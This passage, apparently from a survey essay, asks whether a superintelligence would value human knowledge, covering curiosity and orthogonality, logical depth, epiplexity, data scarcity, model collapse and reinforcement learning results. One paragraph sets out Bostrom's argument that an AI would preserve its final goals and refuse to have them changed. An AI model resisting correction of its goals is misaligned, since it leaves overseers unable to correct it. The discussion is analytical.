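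They also reply that a novel offers more than information, and that the experience of reading it may itself be worth repeating. This suggests that a taste for human works could outlast curiosity about them. A system that was only curious would stop reading Tennyson once he had nothing left to teach it, but one that enjoyed reading him might go back forever, as the other agent does to its cheesecake.

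### Whether knowledge would change its goals

Orthogonality conflicts with the philosophical view that a rational agent that learned enough would come to want different things. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* presents this as a dispute between followers of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans think learning about the world can show an agent how to satisfy its desires, but should not change them. Kantians think some things are worth wanting and others are not, so more knowledge should change what an agent wants, and rational agents should eventually agree.

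The essay describes one way a superintelligence might give up its old goals. Even a system that wanted knowledge only for its usefulness would not be satisfied with our shallow understanding of the universe, and its research might reveal a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value. The change could be much more complete than any human conversion because the system could reprogram itself.

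A reader commenting under the essay disputes both halves of this history. The reader says Hume knew that facts can change desires. For example, someone who wants to drink a glass of gin will stop wanting it when they learn that the glass contains gasoline. A Humean could reply that the person's underlying desire, for gin, hasn't changed. The reader's point about Kant is more damaging. The reader argues that Kant's moral law is a formal principle that doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, a perfectly Kantian superintelligence might have to respect certain limits on its actions and still have no interest in reading history.

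Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. He suggests that even if some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also separates intelligence from rationality, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about what he will feel on Tuesdays. The man would schedule great suffering for a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Perhaps this is irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

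This is a good defence of the claim that an intelligent system with strange goals is possible. It leaves open whether a superintelligence that was also rational, in the richer Kantian sense, would come to value knowledge for its own sake. Such a system would become curious if knowledge is worth having for its own sake and if understanding this is enough to make a rational agent want it, but both conditions are controversial. The system might also value some knowledge more than the rest, preferring cosmology to the letters of Pliny the Younger. An Oxford University Press publication makes a similar point about friendliness, because the God whom a superintelligence discovered might be one to whom people were irrelevant.

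### Interests acquired from human text

Philosophers can show that an incurious superintelligence is possible without knowing what training would produce. In a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training on human writing makes human-like motives more likely than they suppose. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which rewarded people for spreading their genes but left them wanting sex, sweet food and much else. Carlsmith notes that natural selection could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are very early, so later training can use those concepts.

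Carlsmith's examples are moral, but the argument also applies to curiosity. Human writing is full of people who wonder about things, get bored and change the subject, and it shows what they tend to wonder about. A system that learned its motives partly from such text might be more interested in a royal scandal than in most of chemistry, as many people are, even though no formula for curiosity would pick out the scandal. Such a system would be much closer than Schmidhuber's compressor to the kind of curiosity Musk hopes for.

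The argument has limits, since a system can understand a motive perfectly without having it, as a good novelist understands a murderer. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that today's systems have alien motives, to the extent that they have motives at all, and that more powerful ones built in similar ways would too, but he doubts that this has to end in disaster. He also complains that people worried about AI often count its strange behaviour as evidence and ignore cases where it behaves well in new situations.

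Curiosity might also arise without human text. In the forum discussion *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, one participant suggests that human values may be more generic than they look, and may arise partly from drives towards curiosity and power that other minds would share. The post they are discussing argues instead that training tends to find simple goals, so even a near miss of human values is extremely unlikely. Another participant asks why evolution, which is not interesting, could produce interesting creatures if machine learning can't. But humans are only one example, and a biased one, since they also judge what counts as interesting.

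Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, "just like humans did". If training rewarded an AI early on for exploring at random, they say, the AI might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though these would very likely differ from human curiosity. They also think an AI with such a drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, because almost any agent with limited resources has a reason to use them efficiently.

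That last step is doubtful if the drive has become a final goal. Bostrom argues that agents generally have a reason to preserve their final goals, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same reasoning when they say that the titanium cube maker would refuse to become curious. The reasoning also applies to an AI that values learning for its own sake. It would expect to learn less if it replaced its curiosity with a calculation, and would count that as a loss. It would therefore usually keep its curiosity, just as an agent that starts without curiosity would usually stay that way.

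Much then depends on whether the system would endorse its curiosity or regard it as a nuisance. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly distinguish having a drive from endorsing it. Someone who craves sugar may gladly take a pill that removes the craving, but someone who loves crosswords would probably refuse a similar pill, even if it freed up an hour a day. The system might want to be rid of a habit of exploring left over from early training, as the person with the craving does. But people mostly praise curiosity in their writing, and a system that had learned from that writing what sort of mind to be might want to stay curious.

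## How much human knowledge could be worked out instead of read

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and writes down the results. Every sequence is equally likely, so the chance of guessing the right one is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Intelligence doesn't improve the odds, because nothing the guesser knows bears on how the coin landed. A superintelligence could learn the sequence only by reading the list or watching the tosses.

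Few human records are that unpredictable. A system that knew the English climate could guess whether it rained in Bath on a given day in 1790 and be right more often than not. But if a diary contained 1,000 independent details and the system had a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly, its chance of getting them all right would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵.

The words of an extinct language are hard to work out by reasoning, much like the results of past coin tosses, because the sound of a word usually has little to do with its meaning. Scholars know from inscriptions that the Etruscan word for "son" was *clan*, and nobody could have worked that out by thought alone. If a language left no inscriptions, descendants or borrowed words, its vocabulary is probably lost for good.

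People can sometimes use surviving traces to work out what no record preserves. Patel gave an example in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, his 2025 interview with Scott Alexander and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The archaeologist David Anthony noticed that languages from India to Europe have related words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse". Since people have had such technologies for only about 6,000 years, he inferred that the languages came from a single group who already had them. About a decade later, DNA evidence pointed to the Yamnaya, a people of the Eurasian steppe. Researchers could identify this people from language and remains even though they left no writing, but could not recover what any of them said on a particular day.

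The physicist Charles Bennett argued in *Computation and Civilization* (2013) that most such details have left the planet. He showed a photograph of the craters that raindrops made in drying mud near Las Vegas in 1965, a few days before more rain washed them away. While the craters lasted, light bounced off them and carried their pattern into space. The pattern may still exist there, but someone would have to travel faster than light to catch up with it. By Bennett's estimates, the heat that leaves each square metre of the Earth in a year carries away at least ten million times as much information as new rock can preserve.

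Other traces still exist, but nobody can read them yet. For several centuries, Venetians dropped a gold ring into their lagoon each year to symbolise the city's marriage to the sea. Bennett thinks the positions of the rings are still recorded in the mud, whereas the pattern of foam on his previous morning's cappuccino is most likely gone. A superintelligence with better instruments could find the rings without Venetian archives. But much of what historians want to know, such as what two people said to each other over supper, has most likely been lost, as the foam pattern was.

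### The work a message saves

A reader could in principle work out a theorem without being told it, so a message that contains one saves the reader some computation. In 1988, Bennett proposed a measure of this saving called logical depth. A message's logical depth is roughly how long a standard computer takes to run the shortest program that prints the message. The measure uses the shortest program because that program is the simplest explanation of the message.

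A string of a million 1s is shallow, because a very short program can print it almost at once. The results of a million coin tosses are shallow too, because the shortest program just contains the results and prints them. A table of all the eclipses in the next thousand years is deeper. A short program could produce it from the law of gravity and the present positions and speeds of the Sun, Moon and planets, but only after a long calculation.

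A program could also contain the whole eclipse table and print it immediately. Bennett's exact definition, in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), accounts for such programs. A message is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that computes it in less than time *d* is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. Bennett treats the extra bits as ad hoc assumptions. If *s* is 20, any quicker explanation of the table relies on a coincidence with odds of about one in a million.

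Bennett suggested in 1988 that the value of a message is the work its author did that its reader doesn't have to repeat. This is a good account of what a proof is worth to a reader who already accepts the axioms. It can't cover all of a message's value, because a record of coin tosses takes little computation to produce and could still be worth a fortune to someone who had bet on them.

Prime factors are a simple example. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. A reader can find them by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and will succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. A reader who is told that the factors are 83 and 97 can check this with one multiplication. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, a phone could still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to find the factors in a reasonable time. Much of the encryption on the internet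 depends on this difficulty. In Bennett's terms, the factors are deep relative to the number, because every short program that computes them from the number seems to be slow.

The faster a superintelligence could think, the less time it would save by reading what people had already worked out. Suppose a proof took a mathematician ten years to find, and a superintelligence could do the same work a thousand times faster. Reading the proof would save it less than four days, so it would give up much less to get the proof than a person would. But if it also read a thousand times faster, reading the proof would still take the same fraction of the time needed to find it, and the superintelligence would have just as much reason as a person to search for an existing proof before starting work.

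Speed helps much less with problems where the work grows exponentially. If the only way to find a secret key is to try every possibility, each extra bit in the key doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle keys only about 20 bits longer. Factoring is easier than that, and a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Bennett notes that quantum computers would solve some problems much faster, but not others.

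A superintelligence might also find better methods. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and mathematicians have not even ruled out that P = NP, which would mean, roughly, that any answer that is quick to check is also fairly quick to find. Bennett says such a world is hard to imagine and that most computer scientists avoid thinking about it. He also imagines a machine that could immediately answer almost any mathematical question of practical interest. It still couldn't forecast the weather far ahead, because it would lack good enough data and some events are inherently random.

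A superintelligent system could probably work out most human theories for itself. People developed them with slow brains in a few thousand years, so a system that did more thinking in a month than all the mathematicians in history have done could, in principle, redo most of their work. The main exceptions are things people made with help from slow natural processes. Farmers have been selecting wheat for about 10,000 years, and the plant's DNA contains the results of many harvests that nobody wrote down.

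IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* describes a theory of communication in which a sender can leave out anything the receiver can deduce. For a sufficiently powerful reader, an encyclopedia of mathematics might shrink to a few pages of definitions and axioms, while one of history would shrink much less.

### What a limited reader can learn

In standard information theory, a calculation that involves no chance can't add information to its inputs, so a book of chess strategy would contain little that isn't already in the rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this makes sense only for a reader with unlimited computing power. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a reader with limited computing power can find in some data.

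To define it, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*, and pick the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

*X* is the data, and |*P*| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this reader. If the best program for a library is 1 million bits long and leaves 3 million bits of unpredictable detail, the library's epiplexity is 1 million bits. Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn from the data, unlike logical depth, which measures how long a calculation takes.

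What a reader could learn from the puzzle devices that Yudkowsky described to Schmidhuber depends on the reader's limits. A reader with unlimited time could find the hidden seeds, but Finzi and colleagues prove that, to a reader with realistic limits, the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks almost entirely random and has almost no learnable structure.

Calculation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

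| Rule | Looks random to the model | Structure the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Very little | Very little |
| 30 | Almost everything | Almost none |
| 54 | A moderate amount | A lot |

The three rules are equally simple and took the same number of steps to run. The model soon learned all there was to learn about rule 15, made no progress with rule 30, and kept improving with rule 54. So a reader can't tell from the length of a simple rule whether its consequences are worth studying.

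Conway's Game of Life illustrates why human concepts are useful. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the game by applying its rules to every cell. A weaker observer would do better to learn about gliders, small patterns that move across the grid in a regular way, even though they aren't part of the rules. Concepts like inflation and jealousy are useful to people for much the same reason. A superintelligence could not simulate a country atom by atom either, so it would need shortcuts. It might invent better ones than ours, but ours would be a reasonable place to start.

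How much a reader learns from information also depends on its order. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position given first. It is easy to work out the position from the moves but hard to do the reverse. With enough computation, models trained on the harder order predicted their data less well but learned more structure from it. Finzi and colleagues mention two primes and their product as another case where order matters. A superintelligence could therefore learn more from human texts by rearranging them, though this would add no new facts.

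Epiplexity has limits as a guide to what is worth reading. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness for a particular task. They also find that typical datasets contain far more apparent randomness than structure. In human records, some of that "randomness" would be names, dates and measurements, which are often what a reader is looking for.

### Physics from a falling apple

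In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky made a famous claim about how little a superintelligence would need to see. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are a thousand times as common as in ours. One night the stars start to flicker, one every second, and each flicker turns out to be one bit of a message. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when about 4 million bits have arrived.

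Scientists spend years looking for patterns in the message, and two theories survive. One is that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later another picture arrives, which fits this theory and shows that some of the objects have moved. The third picture shows how the motion is changing, and physicists have to make major changes to their laws for this other universe. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

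Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

He agrees that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but he thinks the limit is very high. An observer can expect each bit to eliminate at most half of the probability still assigned to the possible explanations, so 10,000 ideal bits could pick out one theory from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally likely ones. An uncompressed 640 by 480 pixel colour image contains more than 7 million bits.

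This calculation assumes that the bits are relevant. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a bit unrelated to a question can't help answer it. Much of the best-known reply to the story, written in 2023 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, is about such bits. In it, titotal points out that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains no more useful information than one from a cheap camera. Later frames of a falling apple also mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. By frame 20, a viewer already knows that the apple is accelerating steadily, so frame 21 adds almost nothing.

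The frames would also fit far too many theories. The apple might be falling because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground attracts everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires a mass outside the picture about 10²⁵ times larger than anything in it. A viewer who prefers simple explanations and has never heard of planets would have little reason to choose it.

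Filming two apples would not help much, because if they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their gravity would move each of them by only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody performs an experiment like that by accident.

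General relativity would be harder still to establish, because its predictions are so close to Newton's. The early evidence came from a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and from photographs of starlight passing near the Sun during an eclipse. titotal also reveals that the pictures of an apple and some grass in his essay are computer graphics, made by software that included neither theory of gravity, so a system that deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the scene.

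titotal and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would consider Newton's theory very likely after seeing three frames of an apple, and relativity fairly likely after seeing one frame each of an apple and a blade of grass. titotal admits that the passage may mean only that it would think of the equations. Yudkowsky may well be right on that weaker reading, because a mind that could run through all reasonably simple laws of physics would eventually come to relativity. But it would also come to a huge number of wrong theories, and it couldn't use relativity to correct a satellite's clock until it had some reason to prefer relativity to the others.

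titotal agrees that an AI could get from the same data to the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did. What it couldn't do is dispense with the experiments. That leaves a clear role for scientific records, which contain the results of a great many experiments that isolate one cause at a time. A system with its own laboratories could repeat most of them, but each result it accepted would be one fewer apparatus to build.

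The end of Yudkowsky's story also supports the view that records stay useful. The people get access to the aliens' equivalent of the internet. Although they are far more intelligent than the aliens, they read some of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had.

### Fifty thousand years of trial and error

Much practical knowledge came from neither theory nor planned experiments. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in 1861 on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves and ate a lot of it, but they grew steadily weaker and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

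Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that probably made it much less harmful, such as grinding it with plenty of water. Nobody knew about vitamins in 1861, but over many generations people could have kept the methods that worked without learning why. Burke and Wills were intelligent, but they could not reason out which steps in the recipe mattered, and the illness came on too slowly for them to find out in time.

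Patel put Henrich's argument to Alexander and Kokotajlo as a challenge to their forecast of very rapid progress. He said a clever newcomer can starve where food is plentiful, because survival depends much less on intelligence than on experimenting and passing knowledge down. Alexander replied that the comparison was unfair because Aboriginal Australians had a head start of about 50,000 years. He thought a team of ethnobotanists with modern technology could work out which Australian plants are safe to eat in far less time. A superintelligence would do even better, because it would learn more from each example and could share the work among many copies of itself.

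Alexander is right that a head start is different from an ability nobody else could match. But he concedes a lot to Henrich in his example. The ethnobotanists would arrive knowing chemistry and medicine, which are themselves the result of centuries of trial and error. Ethnobotany is also the study of how people use plants, so their quickest method would be to ask the locals.

Kokotajlo suggested another comparison, in which a group of people from today go back to ancient Rome and try to start the Industrial Revolution. They know roughly what happened, but they have never built a steam engine. Patel said he would rather send them than a superintelligence that knew nothing of later history. Kokotajlo thought the superintelligence would do better because it could work out for itself that burning fuel to make steam might drive machines, and it would need fewer attempts to get them working.

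They also disagreed about how inventions happen. Patel thinks the pioneers of steam power were mostly tinkering without a plan. Alexander answered that lucky discoveries tend to come to very able people who have worked on something related for years. For example, the drug Ozempic came out of research on the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. He added that a superintelligence could simulate much more before building anything. If engineers now learn half of what they need from simulations and the rest from physical tests, he imagines a superintelligence learning 90% from simulations and so needing only a fifth as many physical tests. It would first have to know enough about the materials to simulate them properly.

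The nardoo recipe can show how much time a tradition might save. Suppose a cook can include or omit each of ten steps, such as soaking and roasting, which gives 1,024 possible recipes. If each takes a month to test, trying them one at a time could take 85 years. Someone who already had a working recipe could leave out one step at a time and learn in ten months which steps were unnecessary, provided that the steps didn't affect one another.

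A superintelligence could run all 1,024 tests at the same time instead of trying recipes at random, or it could look for the enzyme in a laboratory and finish in an afternoon. The laboratory method depends on already knowing which substances are harmful, and for slow effects that knowledge has to come from observing people. Wills provided some of it in a diary he kept almost until he died, where he described getting weaker on a diet that satisfied his appetite. It would be unethical to repeat this as an experiment.

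## Whether training on human data limits what a system can learn

A language model trained on Wills's diary could learn what he observed, but it might also repeat his mistakes. Human text could limit what such a system learns because there may be too little of it, it may contain too many errors, or it may leave out something the system needs. More text of the same kind would fix a shortage, but it would do little to correct errors that most writers share and would not supply facts that nobody has recorded.

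### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the supply of human-written text in *Will we run out of data?*, and later revised it with figures for 2024. They measured text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. A token is about 0.8 English words and takes up about 4 bytes. They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion web pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text each. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

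Villalobos and colleagues thought that only 10% to 40% of this text was good enough for training, though developers could usefully train a model on that part several times. They expected the effective supply to be about 400 trillion tokens by the time developers used it up. When they wrote, the largest known training sets contained 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in a little under four years. Their median forecast for when developers would exhaust the supply was 2028, with a likely range from 2026 to 2032.

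That range of years has now begun. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the pool of training data as steadily shrinking, but outsiders can't tell exactly how close the largest developers are to using it up. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data because the companies did not disclose the size of the training sets.

Hiring writers would not relieve the shortage much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social networks contain perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and it would seriously violate people's privacy. Language models are a much cheaper source of text. OpenAI's models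 reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

A shortage of text limits present training methods more than it limits learning in general. Someone who read 300 words a minute for twelve hours a day would read about 4 billion words in 50 years, about one three-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training set, and people become good physicists after reading far less. A system that learned as efficiently as they do would have more text than it needed. The amount of text therefore probably doesn't prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, although it may prevent them from building one by enlarging today's models.

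### Training on a model's own output

When models learn from the output of earlier models, they can lose information about the original human data over several generations, and their output can become more uniform and less realistic. The computer scientist Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues named this effect "model collapse" in 2023.

Rare things are especially easy to lose when one model is trained on another's output. Suppose one in 1,000 letters in an archive mentions a lyrebird, and a model that reproduces this proportion exactly writes 1,000 new letters. There is a 37% chance that none of the new letters mentions a lyrebird. If none does, a second model trained only on those letters would never learn that lyrebirds exist.

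Training models on the output of earlier models does much less damage if the original data is kept. Suppose researchers estimate the average height in a country by measuring 100 people, and heights there typically differ from the average by 10 cm. Their estimate will typically be off by about 1 cm. A model then generates 100 heights, scattered in the same way around that estimate, and the next model estimates the average from those alone. Each round adds a new error to the old ones. If each model instead learns from every height so far, including the 100 real ones, new batches shift the estimate less and less.

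| Round | Typical error, learning from the latest batch only | Typical error, learning from everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 2 | 1.4 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 10 | 3.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 100 | 10.0 cm | 1.3 cm |

The error in the last column never goes above 1.3 cm. The square of its exact limit is π²/6 (about 1.64), the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also found that models avoided collapse when real and synthetic data accumulated.

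Other researchers reached an apparently opposite conclusion. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. If half of the heights come from a source that is 2 cm too tall on average, the estimate will end up 1 cm too tall however many heights there are. This error never disappears, but it doesn't grow either. *Position* (2025) emphasises that the error grows without limit when new data replace the old, but not when they accumulate. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that keeping the original data works for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some other models collapse severely anyway.

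All this research assumes that nobody corrects the synthetic data. The invented heights could never improve on the estimate from the 100 real measurements, because they contain no new information about anyone's height. A checker, such as AlphaProof's proving system, changes this by throwing out wrong answers. A superintelligence could therefore train on its own output without getting worse if it could test that output. Where it couldn't, it would have good reason to keep the human originals.

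### How an imitator can surpass its sources

If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, because all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in another 43.2%. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if the three judges all learned from the same faulty textbook and make their mistakes in the same cases, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, voting makes things worse, and the majority is right in 35.2% of cases.

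Training a language model on many people's text can produce a vote of this kind among them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with chess. They trained small language models to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, and lost if it could not produce a legal move in five attempts.

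The researchers varied a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each move as often as it predicts the human players would. If 60% of players would find the right move and the rest would make various blunders, the model blunders 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the move it rates most likely, which is in effect the players' most common choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best of the players it imitates, because its average result is the average of theirs.

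At sampling temperatures near zero, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions in which a typical weak player would have blundered. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Stronger players also chose more similar moves, so a majority vote among them would correct fewer mistakes.

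A chess rating of 1500 is far below master level, and Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors does not show that a model can devise something no human expert could. The same limit would apply to Silver and Sutton's agent that learned from the thinkers of 5,000 years ago. Most of those thinkers might have attributed events to spirits, in which case a majority vote among them would not correct that error.

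In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model could surpass its human sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model got more than 80% of them right. This worked because the experts' mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

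Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also trained the model on writing from experts who each specialised in some topics. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each one knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided that they wrote mostly about what they knew. A chatbot can know more about cryptography than a lawyer does for the same reason, because it learns from specialists in many fields.

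The models had more difficulty combining facts when no single expert knew all of them. One expert might know who a person's employer was, and another might know where that employer was born. When asked where the person's employer was born, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It was right more than 60% of the time when it could write out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues note that their work does not cover the discovery of new skills.

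These results show that a system trained to imitate people can surpass the best individual. A system that combined the knowledge of the best historian, the best chemist and the best plumber would know more than any person, and it might find connections that specialists had missed. But its knowledge would still consist of what people had written and what followed fairly directly from it.

Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it did, which is another reason a system that learns from text isn't limited to human ability. Someone can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that reliably predicted the primes after reading the product would have to be able to factor it. Similarly, a chemist who reports the result of an experiment only has to read an instrument, while a model that predicts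 the result has to understand some chemistry. A network can therefore keep improving its predictions well after it understands the subject as well as the writers did. But rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that the network will acquire it, and a network that can't factor the number will just learn to spread probability over the possible digits.

### Whether trial and error adds anything new

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new or only makes them better at finding answers they could already produce. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

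The debate relies on a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose training greatly improves a model at problem A but makes it give up on an approach that occasionally solved problem B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
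|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, first attempt | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Before training, 256 attempts | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| After training, first attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| After training, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

On the first attempt the trained model looks far better. Over 256 attempts the base model solves more.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in many real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on olympiad-style mathematics and tested it on 821 problems it had not trained on. Its first-attempt score rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On a well-known competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23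 and no others.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to most of these problems. Results were similar in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test. They suggest that the model explores only by varying what it already tends to write, so training can reward only approaches it sometimes tries. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had.

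Later work has weakened the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model. In Yue and colleagues' own comparison of six training methods, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model over 256 attempts on the same test. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to the problems developers choose to train on. A model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If it succeeds once, its chance per attempt is probably around one in eight, which makes success within 256 attempts almost certain. Further training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it makes the model's answers less varied.

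Over the last three-quarters of one training run, the average first-attempt score on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score over 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. After training only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, the model surpassed the base model over 256 attempts on difficult tests.

Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary training enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of these gains may not be real, because a model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 28% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a different remedy and concludes that most of its benefit came from keeping the ability to solve problems the base model could occasionally solve, though it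 tested only one family of models.

Better evidence that models learn something new comes from training them to combine skills. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example by making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 7 + 5. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on this game could solve puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements that were not in the training data. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports training models on pairs of linked problems and testing them on chains of three. The smallest model solved 69.4% of the chains, against 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the largest solved 78.4%, against 58.5%.

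Such combinations seem to depend on the model already having the parts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations when earlier training had supplied each component skill, and otherwise mostly amplified what the model had already learned. It may also matter when reinforcement learning begins. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying it directly to a partly pretrained model improved scores for both 1 and 32 attempts. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning clearly improved only the one-attempt score. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features linked to reasoning inside a model that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clearly present by the end.

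The newest results have not settled the matter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), from November, concludes flatly that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. Its main evidence is that a 14-billion-parameter model improved by 2.1 percentage points on the first attempt while its score over 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test with 30 problems, losing one problem would produce a fall of that size. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, from the same month, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model whose score over 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also think the model had the knowledge from the start, partly because it got no better at representing reasoning mistakes internally. That is plausible for the 94.5% of problems it could already solve, but it doesn't explain the additional ones.

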